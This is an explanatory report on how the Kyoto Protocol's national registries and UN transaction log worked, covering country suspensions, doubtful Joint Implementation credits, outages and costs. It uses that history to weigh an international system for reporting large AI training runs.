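# The Kyoto Protocol's national registries and central transaction log as a model for reporting AI training runs

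## National registries, the central log and the AI question

The Kyoto Protocol is a 1997 treaty under which industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Countries could trade parts of those limits, and each kept track of its trades in a national registry, an electronic database of accounts. A United Nations computer system, the international transaction log (the log), connected the registries and checked each proposed transaction before the registries could complete it. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the Protocol's parent treaty, administered the log.

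Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments collected the records and stayed responsible for them, while a central system that owned nothing checked the records against common rules. This division of labour interests people who think about AI because some governments now require developers to report their largest training runs, and an international agreement on such reports would have to divide the work in some way.

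### Targets as a stock of units

People usually describe a Kyoto target as a percentage cut. The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* does contain one, an overall reduction of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, but for accounting purposes the treaty turned each country's target into a quantity of tonnes. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, rules and guidelines for emissions trading under Article 17* (2005) appeared together with the accounting rules, which give the formula:

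assigned amount = the country's treaty percentage × its emissions in the base year × 5

The base year was normally 1990, though countries leaving central planning could choose another. The factor of five accounts for the five years from 2008 to 2012. In *U.N. Completes Carbon Trading Link Under Kyoto*, Gerard Wynn of Reuters put Japan's limit at 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or about 6 billion tonnes over the period.

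Once reviewers had accepted this figure, it stayed fixed. The government then had to create one electronic unit for every tonne in its own registry before any trading began. Each unit's serial number showed the period, the country of origin and the type of unit. At the end of the period, the country had to "retire" at least one unit for every tonne it had emitted, by moving the units into an account from which they could not be moved again.

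A country could therefore exceed its original limit and still comply if it obtained more units elsewhere. Japan looked likely to need them. According to Wynn, its emissions had just exceeded the annual limit by 150 million tonnes in one year. Five such years would leave a gap of 750 million units.

Four main types of unit could fill a gap like that, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (a measure that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale):

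- Assigned amount units were the country's original stock, one for each tonne of its limit.
- Certified emission reductions rewarded projects in developing countries, which had no Kyoto limits of their own. The scheme behind them was the Clean Development Mechanism, or CDM.
- Emission reduction units rewarded projects in countries that did have limits.
- Removal units stood for carbon that forests and other land had absorbed.

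Countries could use the four types of unit largely interchangeably to meet their targets, but the types affected the total number of units differently. To make an emission reduction unit, the host country's registry took a unit it already held, added a project number and changed the type code in the serial number, so the total did not grow. A certified emission reduction was a new unit from a country without a limit, so it let the industrialised countries as a group emit one tonne more. That was harmless to the atmosphere only if the project had really saved a tonne, which depended on what happened at a site such as a factory or wind farm, not on the bookkeeping.

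### Why the bookkeeping had to be shared

Kyoto units existed only in databases, much like modern shares and bonds. *Registries under the Kyoto Protocol* (2002), a UNFCCC technical paper for the officials designing the system, compared this arrangement to the central depositories that hold investors' securities as electronic records. Governments answering a questionnaire for the paper named other models, including systems for exchanging value added tax information and schemes for trading milk and manure.

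One database is enough to track a unit that stays in one country, but a transfer between countries involves two registries, each under a different government. If a French company sells a thousand units to a Japanese one, the French registry has to remove them and the Japanese registry has to add them. If the removal fails, both countries can count the same thousand tonnes towards their targets, and the Japanese registry will show no error. If the addition fails, the buyer has paid for units it hasn't received.

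The party harmed by an error of the second kind will complain. Double counting may give neither party to the deal a reason to complain, because the seller keeps both the money and the units and the buyer gets what it paid for, but it harms every other country in the treaty. This is a good reason not to leave the matching of records to the two registries involved.

The 2005 rules allow each unit to sit in only one account in one registry at a time. Describing the log's purpose in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol Moves Closer To Emission Trading*, Yvo de Boer, then head of the climate secretariat, promised that no allowance would ever go missing and that "none may be conjured out of thin air".

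Countries shared bookkeeping rules but did not have to use the same software. When the secretariat sent out its questionnaire in 2002, about half of the 24 governments that replied had not started on a registry, and only the United Kingdom had a system running, which was for its domestic emissions trading. The UNFCCC paper warned that standards prescribing particular hardware or software could hinder countries that wanted to build registries around their own needs. The standards had to specify the format of the data and the order of the messages.

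### The parts of the system

National registries handled the day-to-day transactions. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2008) counted 33 registries in operation at the end of October 2008 and five still to connect, for a total of 38. One belonged to the European Community itself, so the network covered 37 countries. The United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it, had no registry in the network.

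Each registry held accounts for the government and for any companies the government had authorised to trade. The government remained responsible for meeting its target, whatever its companies did with their units. Registries also had to publish account holders' names and contact details, and yearly totals of units held. AI developers may not accept as much openness as carbon-market participants did.

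The UNFCCC secretariat ran a separate registry for the projects in developing countries, under the authority of the CDM's executive board. The secretariat created the credits there and sent them to national registries. Only project participants could have accounts, and they could not trade with each other inside the registry. The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol emissions trading system goes global* (2008) reported more than 1,180 registered projects in 49 countries and projected that they would yield over 2.7 billion credits by the end of 2012.

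Every message between registries passed through the log's communications hub. The UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) states that the log neither held units nor started transactions. The UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log* describes the basic exchange, in which a registry proposed a transaction, the log either cleared it or returned an error code, and the registry then completed or abandoned it.

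The log checked the creation of units, their transfer between countries, and their cancellation or retirement, all of which affected how many units a country could count. It did not check transfers between two ordinary accounts in the same registry. A sale from one German company to another, for example, left Germany's total unchanged, so it did not matter under the Kyoto rules.

The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2007) describes links from the log to other UN databases, which supplied the officially reviewed figures it needed for its automatic checks. One database held each country's assigned amount, which the log used to verify that a government was not creating more units than its limit allowed. Another held the results of CDM projects, which the log compared with new credits.

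The central log checked transactions against figures that people had settled beforehand in a slow process. Each government reported its emissions, a team of experts reviewed the report, and a compliance committee could correct it. The log did not measure emissions, so if the reviewers had accepted a wrong number, it would have kept clearing transactions that agreed with that number. The log was fast because people had already done a large amount of work, and a similar system for another purpose would need equivalent work.

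The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, added a second set of rules for European countries. It obliges power stations and factories to hold a permit, called an EU allowance, for each tonne they emit. From 2008 to 2012 every EU allowance was also a Kyoto unit, so a sale from a Polish company to a Spanish one fell under both sets of rules. The European Commission kept its own transaction log for the EU rules, first called the CITL and later the EUTL. According to the UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025), the UN log applied the Kyoto checks and then forwarded the details to the EU log for the additional ones. Transfers between countries outside the EU system, such as Japan and New Zealand, did not go through the EU log.

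### From decision to closure

The system took six years to get from a decision to a first transaction, and nearly one more to reach most of its users.

- 10 November 2001: governments requested the log in the UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts under Article 7, paragraph 4* (2001), part of a package known as the Marrakesh Accords.
- 2004: technical experts completed the detailed standards for exchanging data. They covered nine kinds of transaction, of which the log would check eight.
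- Late 2005: the Protocol had entered into force that February, and its members confirmed the rules at their first meeting. They asked for a log to which registries could connect by April 2007.
- 14 November 2007: the log began operating with the CDM registry and Japan's national registry, and the first credits moved from one to the other.
- 16 October 2008: after ten days of switching over, 25 registries in the EU trading system came online together. The UNFCCC expected this to enlarge the market from about 24 billion tonnes to almost 50 billion.
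- 9 September 2023: the final settlement of a second round of targets ended, and with it the right of national registries to transfer units to each other.
- 31 March 2026: the date that the UNFCCC set for shutting the log down.

### The question for AI

A training run is the computation in which a developer produces an AI model from data. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of FLOP it takes. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The training run for GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI described in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip computes.

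A reporting threshold is the amount of computation above which a training run must be reported to the authorities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training its general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times the figure for GPT-3.

The Commission can receive such notices because EU law already binds the companies that send them. Countries with no common legislature would first have to decide who reports to whom.

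Developers could report training runs directly to a single international body, using one standard form. No government could then edit the reports before they arrived. But the body would need some authority over companies in sovereign states, and it would accumulate commercial secrets and perhaps military ones.

Alternatively, each state could formally declare the training runs under its jurisdiction. Diplomats are used to such declarations, and each country would have one accountable party. But other governments would have to rely on a state's word about companies it may want to protect.

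A third possibility, based on the Kyoto arrangement, is for national registries to collect the details from developers and for a central system to check them against agreed rules and against each other. No published proposal appears to use the Kyoto log as its template, so the case for and against has to start from how the log worked.

One attraction of a central system is that it could add up the parts of a training run split across countries. If a developer based in one country divided a run between rented data centres in two others, each host government might see a computation below the threshold, and the home government might see no computation at all. The central system would need records from all three countries that identified the parts as belonging to one run.

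The analogy is imperfect, though. A Kyoto transfer involved two registries, and the log could compare their records. Most training runs have no foreign buyer whose records would expose a false entry. No state has an assigned amount of computation, reviewed and fixed in advance, against which a machine could check a new report. It may be possible to build substitutes, for example from records of chip sales, but they would have to do the job that years of emissions reviews did for Kyoto.

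Developers may be allowed to report a training run after it has finished, or they may have to wait for an answer before starting. The second arrangement, called pre-clearance, places far greater demands on the central system, because every delay or breakdown there holds up work everywhere else. Kyoto's negotiators chose pre-clearance for their market, so a registry could complete a transfer to another country only after the log had cleared it.

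## Suspended countries and doubtful credits

The expert reviews behind the log's figures also affected which countries could trade. If reviewers doubted that a country could count its own emissions, the Compliance Committee, which judged breaches of the Protocol, could bar that country from trading, and the log would enforce the ban. But no official body barred several hundred million credits that researchers later judged unlikely to represent real emissions cuts, so the log did not block them.

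### From inventory to reference data

A national inventory is a government's yearly estimate of the greenhouse gases that its territory releases and absorbs. Each government's first report under the Protocol contained the inventory for its base year and the assigned amount calculated from it. As the UNFCCC explained in its 2005 note on the checks, the figures then went through four steps before the log could use them:

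1. An expert review team examined the inventory and the calculation.
2. If the team found a problem that the government had not resolved, it recorded a "question of implementation" for the Compliance Committee.
3. The Committee decided whether to take up the question. It could adjust the inventory, correct the assigned amount or find that the country did not qualify to trade.
4. The secretariat entered any changes in its compilation and accounting database, next to the government's original figures. The figures were now official, and an electronic link sent them to the log.

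Every year, governments submitted a new inventory and an account of their units, reviewers examined them, and the transaction log used the results.

| Reviewed information | What the log used it for |
|---|---|
| Assigned amount | Limiting the number of assigned amount units a country could create |
| Carbon absorbed or released by forests and other land | Limiting removal units, or requiring the country to cancel units |
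| Commitment period reserve | Limiting transfers to other countries |
| Eligibility to trade | Allowing transfers abroad, purchases from abroad and the retirement of project credits from developing countries |

The commitment period reserve was the minimum quantity of units that a country had to keep in its registry. It equalled 90 per cent of the assigned amount or five times the latest annual emissions, whichever was lower. An error in a country's emissions inventory could therefore change how many units it was able to sell. If the emissions figure set the reserve, a country that understated its annual emissions by 50 million tonnes could sell 250 million units too many.

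A country automatically became eligible 16 months after submitting its first report unless the Compliance Committee ruled against it. Reviewers were supposed to finish within a year, but according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), they took almost 14 months to review the European Community and almost 13 to review Canada. The Committee took more than three months to reach a final decision on Greece. With delays this long, a country with a faulty system could become eligible before the Committee ruled on the fault.

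The Committee warned in October 2008 that a shortage of available experts and inconsistency between review teams could seriously compromise the reviews it depended on. About half of its budget of roughly $2 million for 2008 and 2009 was to come from voluntary government contributions to a trust fund.

### Greece, Bulgaria and Canada's late registry

Of the 31 initial reviews that reached the Committee in the year to October 2008, two, those of Greece and Canada, raised a question of implementation. Bulgaria's initial review raised none, but problems arose later over one of its annual submissions.

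| | Greece | Bulgaria | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question raised | 31 December 2007 | 17 March 2010 | 14 April 2008 |
| Preliminary finding of non-compliance | 6 March 2008 | 12 May 2010 | None |
| Final decision | Suspended, 17 April 2008 | Suspended, 28 June 2010 | Case closed, 15 June 2008 |
| Ruling on request or plan to regain eligibility | 13 November 2008 | 4 February 2011 | Not needed |

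Greece's problem was repeated handovers of its inventory work. A subcontractor had prepared the inventory until the first half of 2007, when the work moved to the environment ministry. By early 2008 the ministry had given part of the work to another outside body. The expert review coincided with the first handover. According to the UNFCCC, the reviewers could not clearly establish who was responsible for what, lacked information on how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and had no chance to meet the new staff. The inventory for 2005 arrived on 23 November 2007, more than seven months late.

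The Committee's enforcement branch, a panel of ten members, suspended Greece by eight votes to one. The branch was judging whether Greece could keep producing reliable inventories, and did not accuse it of reporting a particular false figure. Greece submitted its next inventory on time in April 2008, but the branch held that meeting the deadline did not by itself prove the system worked. It wanted experts to visit Greece and examine an inventory produced by the new team.

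Greece also had to write a plan to fix the problems, which it submitted in July. In October the branch found that the plan contained too little information to assess. According to the UNFCCC, Greece asked on 27 October for the suspension to be lifted, and the branch ruled on the request 17 days later.

Bulgaria's 2009 submission did not follow the reporting guidelines or the accepted scientific guidance. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the country's institutional arrangements and technical competence also appeared insufficient. Experts visited from 4 to 9 October 2010, but their report was not due until November, so the UNFCCC's *Decision to defer the completion of the review and assessment* (2010) delayed completion of the branch's assessment of Bulgaria's plan. The branch restored Bulgaria's eligibility in February 2011, just over seven months after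 suspending it.

For both countries, about 15 weeks passed between the question and the suspension. In the Greek case, the branch stated that the consequences would begin only with the final decision, so the preliminary finding was not yet grounds for the log to reject transactions. This protected a government from losing access to the market before it had answered the charge. It also let a country already under serious doubt trade in the meantime, if it had become eligible.

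Canada had failed to set up its national registry in time. It submitted its initial report in March 2007 but did not start procuring a registry until 5 July. When the reviewers published their report in April 2008, the registry still had no connection to the log. An independent assessment on 12 June found the new registry sufficiently ready, the branch held a hearing on 14 June, and it closed the case the next day. The hearing may have sped up the final steps, but Canada had started procurement nine months before the question reached the Committee.

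Canada then objected to the decision that had cleared it, because the decision said Canada had been out of compliance on the day the review report came out. Canada argued that the branch's mandate covered only whether a country "is not in compliance", in the present tense, and asked the branch to delete the statement. The Committee attached the objection to its annual report. Canada contested the statement even though it faced no penalty, which suggests that publicity alone gave the process some force.

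### How a suspension blocked a transfer

Suppose a Bulgarian company agreed in September 2010 to sell a thousand units to a Dutch company. The Committee's June decision would already have changed Bulgaria's entry in the accounting database, which would have passed the change to the log. Under the 2005 design, the log would reject the transfer when the Bulgarian registry proposed it, because Bulgaria was ineligible, even if the message was correctly formatted and the units were genuine.

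A purchase from abroad would fail too, because the log also checked the buyer's country. The ban stopped every outgoing unit, including units that Bulgarians had bought from countries with excellent inventories. It did not stop sales between Bulgarian companies, because the log did not check those.

If a registry ignored the refusal and completed the transfer, its records would no longer match the log's. Reconciliation, the routine comparison of the two, would expose the difference, and the log would reject later transactions in the same units until someone resolved it. Expert reviewers would also receive the information.

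The ban on Greece had little time to have any practical effect. EU registries did not go live with the log until 16 October 2008, so for the first six months of the suspension the log had no Greek transfers to stop.

### Credits for reductions that may not have happened

A country was suspended only if reviewers noticed that it could not account for its emissions properly. But under joint implementation, the Kyoto scheme that produced emission reduction units, a country could have an acceptable inventory and a working registry and still approve poor projects.

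A project deserved credits only if it was "additional", meaning it would not have gone ahead without the income from selling the credits. A factory that installs efficient boilers because they save money would have cut its emissions anyway. Additionality is hard to establish because assessors must judge what would have happened otherwise.

Governments could approve projects by two routes. Under track 1, a host country that met the eligibility rules set its own procedures, decided whether the reductions were additional and issued the credits. Under track 2, a UN supervisory committee could review the project and its claimed reductions. Track 1 produced 97 per cent of the credits.

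In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin tried to find out how many of these credits represented real reductions. The Stockholm Environment Institute published the study, which the Austrian, Finnish and Swiss governments commissioned. Joint Implementation had issued almost 872 million credits by March 2015, about a third of all project credits issued under Kyoto.

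The researchers drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 projects and programmes registered by April 2014. They chose it to represent the mix of host countries, approval routes and project types, weighted by each project's expected reductions. For each one, they read the design documents and, where available, the auditors' and monitoring reports. They checked whether the project had started long before anyone sought credits for it, and examined the evidence that it needed the money or faced some other obstacle. They then rated the case for additionality as plausible, questionable or not plausible.

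The case was not plausible for 43 per cent of the projects, which included many of the largest and so accounted for 73 per cent of the credits. Another 12 per cent of the credits came from questionable projects, which leaves about 15 per cent with a plausible case. Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledged that their ratings were subjective and based on limited public information. The sample of 60 projects is also small, and a different team might rate some of them differently.

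Their closer look at the six largest project types makes the overall result harder to dismiss as subjective. The largest type, with 26 per cent of all credits, consisted of 78 Ukrainian projects dealing with heaps of coal waste that can catch fire. Most removed the remaining coal so that the heap could not burn. Almost all were registered in 2012 but had started at least four years earlier, so the promise of credits can hardly explain most of them. Together, the projects' claims implied that the heaps had supplied around 30 per cent of all the coal produced in Ukraine, which the researchers considered highly unrealistic.

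Russian projects to use gas that oil fields would otherwise burn off, or flare, supplied another 14 per cent of the credits. Most had started six to nine years before their audit. Their claims implied that without them, Russia's emissions from flaring would have risen well above any level since 1990. The researchers noted that errors in Russia's emissions inventory could also explain the mismatch between the inventory and the claims.

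Projects at nitric acid plants fared well. They destroyed nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that the plants produce as a by-product, and the owners had no financial reason to do so apart from the credits. Two projects that destroyed other industrial gases began with cautious calculations but dropped their safeguards in 2011. A companion article, *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Kollmuss and Schneider, 2015), examined how the chance to earn more credits may have affected the amount of waste gas that Russian chemical plants generated.

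Project developers chose and paid the independent auditors who were supposed to catch weak claims, so an auditor that rejected a poor project could lose a customer. Approving one under track 1 carried little risk, because the UN committee that accredited the auditors did not monitor their work there.

### From doubtful credits to extra emissions

A credit from a worthless project did not automatically add to global emissions, because the host country gave up one of its own units to issue it. Kollmuss and colleagues illustrate this with a country that has 10,000 units and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing, leaving a gap of 2,000 tonnes. If it exports 1,000 credits for a project that changes nothing, it has 9,000 units left and a gap of 3,000 tonnes. The country must cover the extra 1,000 tonnes by cutting emissions elsewhere or buying units.

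Suppose instead that the same country would emit only 6,000 tonnes. It could give away 1,000 units and still have more than it needed, so nobody in the country would have to cut emissions, while the buyer could emit another 1,000 tonnes. The government would also have little reason to examine the project closely, because it would lose only a spare unit for each bad credit.

Most of the scheme's credits came from countries in this comfortable position. The researchers counted a country as having a significant surplus if its average emissions in the five years before 2008 were more than 20 per cent below its target. About 95 per cent of the credits came from such countries, mainly Ukraine and Russia. The study estimated that the scheme may have allowed global emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher than they would otherwise have been. A rough calculation gives much the same figure:

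872 million credits × 0.73 not plausible × 0.95 from surplus countries ≈ 605 million tonnes

The estimate is most open to dispute in how it treats the surplus. If Ukraine and Russia would eventually have sold those units to countries that used them, the bad credits merely replaced other pollution rights. The researchers thought this unlikely. Russia took no target in the second round, so it could not sell its old surplus to countries that did, and new rules restricted Ukraine's use of its own. Buyers had also shown limited interest in surplus units, taking less than 4 per cent of the 13 billion tonnes left over from the first period.

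Surplus assigned amount units had few buyers, but projects could make them easier to sell by converting them into emission reduction units. Companies in the EU trading system, Europe's largest carbon market, could use emission reduction units to meet their obligations, but not another country's assigned amount units. They had used more than 560 million emission reduction units by April 2015, and the study estimated that this may have undermined the EU target by about 400 million tonnes.

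### Consistent records and true records

A credit from one of the Ukrainian coal heaps could satisfy the log at every stage. The main checks in the 2005 design compared the following:

| What the log checked | Why a doubtful credit could pass |
|---|---|
| The country had not created more units than its assigned amount | The original unit was within the limit |
| Nobody had used the serial number before | The original unit had its own number |
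| The registry held the unit, and nobody had cancelled it, retired it or included it in another transaction | The unit existed and was free to move |
| Both countries were eligible to trade | Eligibility concerned national accounting, not the quality of each project |
| The seller would keep its required reserve | Countries with large surpluses had units to spare |

The reserve offered particularly little protection against these credits because it shrank as a country's emissions fell. A country far below its target could therefore export most of its surplus without breaching the reserve.

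Each converted unit carried a project number, which only identified the project. The log assigned this number to a track 1 project after the host government registered it. In the 2005 design, the log received verified reductions for joint implementation projects under track 2. For track 1, the rules left the decision on additionality to the host government, so there was no rule that a check on this decision could have enforced.

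Reconciliation could not have identified doubtful credits either. It compared the total number of units in a registry with the log's figure and, if they differed, checked the serial numbers and transaction histories. The records could match perfectly even if a credit's project had achieved nothing. The log's role, according to the UNFCCC, was to check independently that registries were recording their unit holdings accurately. It could not check project claims, such as whether a coal heap would have burned without the project.

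When records agree with each other, a seller can't keep a unit it has sold. But the records can agree and still be wrong about what happened, if every database has copied the same false statement. This would also apply to a false report about an AI training run.

Outside review might have caught some of the bad credits. Under track 2, the supervisory committee reviewed nine of the 52 projects submitted to it and rejected one, and project types with sound environmental records made up a considerably larger share of the credits than under track 1. That larger share doesn't prove that the committee made the difference, since developers could choose the track that suited their project. Kollmuss and colleagues wanted more international oversight but warned that developers would still know more about their projects than any regulator.

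The coal claims looked wrong when the researchers compared them with national coal production, a figure from outside the carbon accounts. In principle, a central system could make such comparisons routinely, but it would need the outside figures and a rule for how large a mismatch should trigger an inquiry. It would also raise false alarms. For example, if a country estimates nitrous oxide emissions using a standard value per tonne of nitric acid, a plant can install equipment that cuts its emissions without changing the national inventory. Someone would have to investigate the plant to find out which record was wrong.

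## The late start, the European connection of 2008 and the outages

The log could not check a country's transactions until that country's registry had connected to it, and most registries connected about a year and a half late. Once they were connected, the log usually responded quickly and had few unplanned outages. Problems with national registries, the EU log and the messages between the systems caused many of the failed transactions.

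### Planned and actual dates

Technical experts had designed most of the log by 2004, but the secretariat did not have enough money to hire contractors until 2005. In 2006 it chose Trasys, a Belgian company, to write the software. LogicaCMG would run it from two data centres in London, one of them a backup, and answer registries' questions from a service desk in Wales. The European Commission contributed code from the EU log, which it had built from the UN log's specification.

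The UNFCCC had already installed a pilot version and begun testing it with several registries when it published a schedule in November 2006. Live operation started much later than scheduled.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Installation of the pilot version | Mid-October 2006 | October 2006 |
| Live operation with the CDM registry | January–February 2007 | 14 November 2007 |
| Connection of national registries | By April 2007 | 14 November 2007 for Japan, 16 October 2008 for most |
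| Connection of the EU log | April–May 2007 | 16 October 2008 |

Before connecting, each registry had to submit its technical documents, show that it could exchange secure messages with the log, and carry out trial transactions and reconciliations. Japan received the first assessment report confirming that a registry had passed on 9 July 2007, so no national registry was ready by the April deadline. By 21 November, 24 had passed.

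In the UNFCCC's *Progress on the implementation of the international transaction log*, governments commended the secretariat for making the log available within the time they had requested. But the secretariat also ran the CDM registry, which went live about nine months late, so national governments weren't responsible for the whole delay.

New Zealand connected on 3 December 2007 and Switzerland a day later. When the Kyoto targets took effect on 1 January 2008, only three of the countries that had accepted them could trade through the log. Russia joined in March and Hungary in July.

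### The European switch

At least 21 of the 25 registries that connected together in October 2008 had passed their assessments by the end of 2007. Austria passed in July 2007 and then waited 15 months to connect. The UNFCCC's 2008 report doesn't explain the wait, but its description of the preparations suggests a reason. The European registries were already trading with each other through the EU log, so connecting them to the UN log meant moving a working market from one system to another without losing track of what each company owned.

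Moving the registries one at a time could have left some of them trading by the old route and others by the new one. Hungary's separate connection in July shows that a joint switch was not the only way to join, but the other European registries prepared for one together:

- 15–29 May: five registries practised restoring the holdings in their accounts, one of the most complex parts of the switch.
- 23 June–1 July: software developers tested the basic functions of every type of registry software with both logs.
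- 18 July–4 August: all the registries then using the EU log rehearsed the full switch on test systems, including the transfer of EU allowances issued for 2005 to 2007.
- 5–22 August: the registries tested their own installations with both logs.
- 22–26 September: they checked the connections between the live systems.

The developers had already tested their programs separately, but the joint tests revealed more faults. The secretariat recorded these in a shared list and assigned each one to the developer responsible.

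The switch began on 6 October. Norway and Liechtenstein, which also took part in the EU trading system, were the last to connect, on 21 October, two days ahead of schedule. The UNFCCC gives the dates of the switch but not how many days account holders were unable to trade.

Companies waited much longer for project credits, because the CDM registry could send them only to national registries that had connected to the log. A German power company that bought credits in November 2007 could not receive them in its German account for another 11 months. It could agree to a later delivery or, if the rules allowed, use an account in a country that had already connected. The UNFCCC's report has no estimate of how many companies or credits the delay affected.

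The log processed 168 transactions in September 2008 and 9,179 in October.

### Downtime

Registries had to wait for the log's approval, so the secretariat had planned a system that would rarely be unavailable. In the year to October 2008, 43 per cent of transactions finished in under ten seconds, 82 per cent in under a minute and 99 per cent in under ten minutes. These times included the registries' own processing and the time messages took to travel between them.

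The annual reports contain the following availability figures:

| Period | Availability | Planned downtime | Unplanned downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008–September 2009 | 99.63% | 63 hours | 32 hours |
| September 2009–August 2010 | 99.64% | 243 hours | 30 hours |
| October 2010–September 2011 | 99.55% | Not given | Not given |
| November 2011–August 2012 | 99.89% | Not given | Not given |

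The percentages for the first two periods leave out planned downtime. The UNFCCC recorded 1,926 minutes of unplanned downtime in the first period, or 0.37 per cent of the year, which gives the published figure of 99.63 per cent. Including planned downtime lowers availability to about 98.9 per cent. In the following period, the UNFCCC recorded 243 hours of planned downtime, and including it gives about 96.9 per cent. Registries knew about planned outages in advance and could schedule work around them, but they couldn't complete checked transactions while the log was down.

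If the percentages for the last two periods also exclude planned downtime, they imply about 39 and 8 hours of unplanned downtime. These are estimates, and the published series is incomplete because the periods overlap in September 2009 and leave gaps in September 2010 and October 2011. For the year before the first period, the UNFCCC described the log as stable but gave no percentage. It also did not list the dates and lengths of individual outages, so it is unclear from the totals whether traders faced one long interruption or many short ones.

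Some failures clearly came from the log's own equipment. The UNFCCC reported that the log's storage devices broke down several times in 2011. The secretariat considered replacing all the hardware or moving to shared servers, but both options would have raised running costs, so it replaced only the storage. Availability was higher in the next period, although the new equipment may not have been the only reason.

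In March 2010, more than two years after live operation began, the secretariat first tested whether the central log could recover from a disaster. Two national registries and the EU log took part, and the central log's data survived intact. In June 2011 the operator moved the live system to the backup site and back. The test succeeded, but some steps took longer than expected because staff had to protect the data at each stage.

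Registries had no agreed guarantee of service in the log's first year. A working group drafted terms of use, but its members disagreed about the document's legal status, the level of service and the administrator's liability. In 2008 the administrator postponed work on the terms until it understood how well the system performed and what such commitments would cost.

### What an outage stopped

During an outage of the log, registries could not complete transfers to other countries. Governments could not create, cancel or retire units, and the CDM registry could not deliver credits. The units remained in the national registries, so an outage delayed transactions but did not destroy anyone's holdings.

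The system cancelled any transaction that did not finish within 24 hours. Service desk staff contacted the registries about delayed transactions and tried to complete them by hand. By 2009 the desk was open from 8 p.m. on Sunday until midnight on Friday, so a transaction that stalled late on a Friday could expire before the desk reopened.

During an outage, companies could still agree on prices and sign contracts, and they could presumably view their accounts if their national registry was running. Whether they could complete a domestic sale depended on the country. The UNFCCC's figures for the year to October 2009 include no domestic sales from Japan, which suggests that Japanese companies could trade with each other without the log.

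European companies did not have this freedom. Messages about their domestic sales reached the EU log through the UN log, so an outage of the UN log could delay even a sale between two German companies. The UNFCCC's table for that year shows 136,916 completed transfers within single registries, all from countries linked to the EU log. These were three-quarters of the roughly 182,500 completed transactions, counting each transfer between countries once.

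This dependence largely ended in June 2012, when the European registries moved to a shared system under a plan that allowed transfers of EU allowances without a report to the UN log. According to the UNFCCC, the number of transactions the log handled then fell significantly.

### Failed transactions and mismatched records

The UNFCCC called a transaction "terminated" if it ended because a check had found a discrepancy, and counted transactions cancelled after 24 hours separately. It published the monthly rates mostly as charts. According to the 2011 report, about 1 per cent of proposed transactions were terminated after March of that year, by which time the European registries, deliberately suspended in January, had all reopened. Cancellations averaged 0.33 per cent in the year to October 2010 and 0.03 per cent in the following year.

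The UNFCCC also broke down the most common causes of termination in 2010:

| Cause | Share of terminations |
|---|---|
| Limitations in the agreed order of messages | 60% |
| A registry proposed a transaction while the log did not list it as fully operational | 18% |
| The transaction included units whose records did not match | 10% |
| Faults in how national registries followed the standards | 8% |
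| Other causes, including refusal by the receiving registry | 4% |

Most of these transactions failed because the systems were out of sync, and there is no separate category for countries that tried to sell more than the rules allowed. The number of terminations is therefore a poor measure of how much cheating the log prevented. It also doesn't include cases where governments decided not to break the rules because they expected the log to stop them.

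A few national registries caused most of the problems. In 2009, six of them accounted for 89.8 per cent of terminated transactions and 82.4 per cent of failed reconciliations. One registry accounted for 42.3 per cent of the terminations. In February 2009, a badly configured national registry lost 761 messages in a single incident, and many transactions expired as a result. In the year to October 2009, the log's administrator identified 30 registry faults, 23 of which involved a major loss of function. Only seven of the 30 had a fix by the end of the year.

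Problems with the link to the EU log could also stop transactions. In February 2012, one registry proposed more than 80 domestic transfers within two minutes. The UN log never received the EU log's confirmation that it had processed them, so they all timed out after 24 hours. Other large European batches got stuck that month because confirmations arrived late or not at all. It is unclear from the UNFCCC's account whether the EU log failed to send these messages or the network failed to deliver them.

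Another problem was that all the systems stored units in blocks of consecutive serial numbers. If a company held units 1 to 1,000 and sold the first 400, its registry had to split one block into two. After years of trading, a single sale could include a very large number of small blocks, and some transactions and reconciliations became too big to process. In June 2010, 15 registry administrators tested how much their systems could handle and then agreed to limit the number of blocks in each transaction.

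Reconciliation, which took place at night, found no inconsistencies in June 2011, but on one night in August 2012 and another in October, 29 registries had records that did not match the log's. The same number of registries had moved to the shared European system in June 2012, so a likely explanation is a fault in that system, which would have affected every participating country at once. The UNFCCC attributes the mismatches only to two similar incidents.

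The checks also could not detect account holders' mistakes. Several companies accidentally cancelled units, which permanently removed the units from use. In response to the companies' requests for help, the administrators agreed on a procedure for reversing such cancellations without disrupting the countries' accounts.

### Costs and fees

The log cost $6.3 million in 2006 and 2007, while the secretariat was building it. The UNFCCC expected to spend about $4.2 million in each of the next two years. The 2009 estimate works out to about $23 for each transaction completed in the year to October, although much of the spending went on equipment and services that the secretariat needed regardless of the volume of trade.

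The UNFCCC expected to spend €5.5 million over 2010 and 2011 combined. The team had seven posts, five professional and two support, but contractors and consultants took 58 per cent of the money. In 2011 the live and backup systems were the largest item in the contractors' budget, at 46 per cent, and the service desk took another 14 per cent.

Countries paid for the log through annual fees on a fixed scale. In 2012 Germany's fee was €423,577 and Estonia's €779. Many governments paid late. By the end of 2007, only 42 per cent of the $2.5 million due that year had been paid, and the secretariat had to borrow from other funds. Exchange rates also made the funding uncertain, because the fees were in dollars and more than half the costs were in euros. From 2010 the secretariat set both the budget and the fees in euros and kept a reserve worth about a month's spending.

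According to UNFCCC (2010), governments had paid all the fees for 2008, 2009 and 2010 by 15 November 2010. But on 1 April 2011 they still owed 35 per cent of that year's fees.

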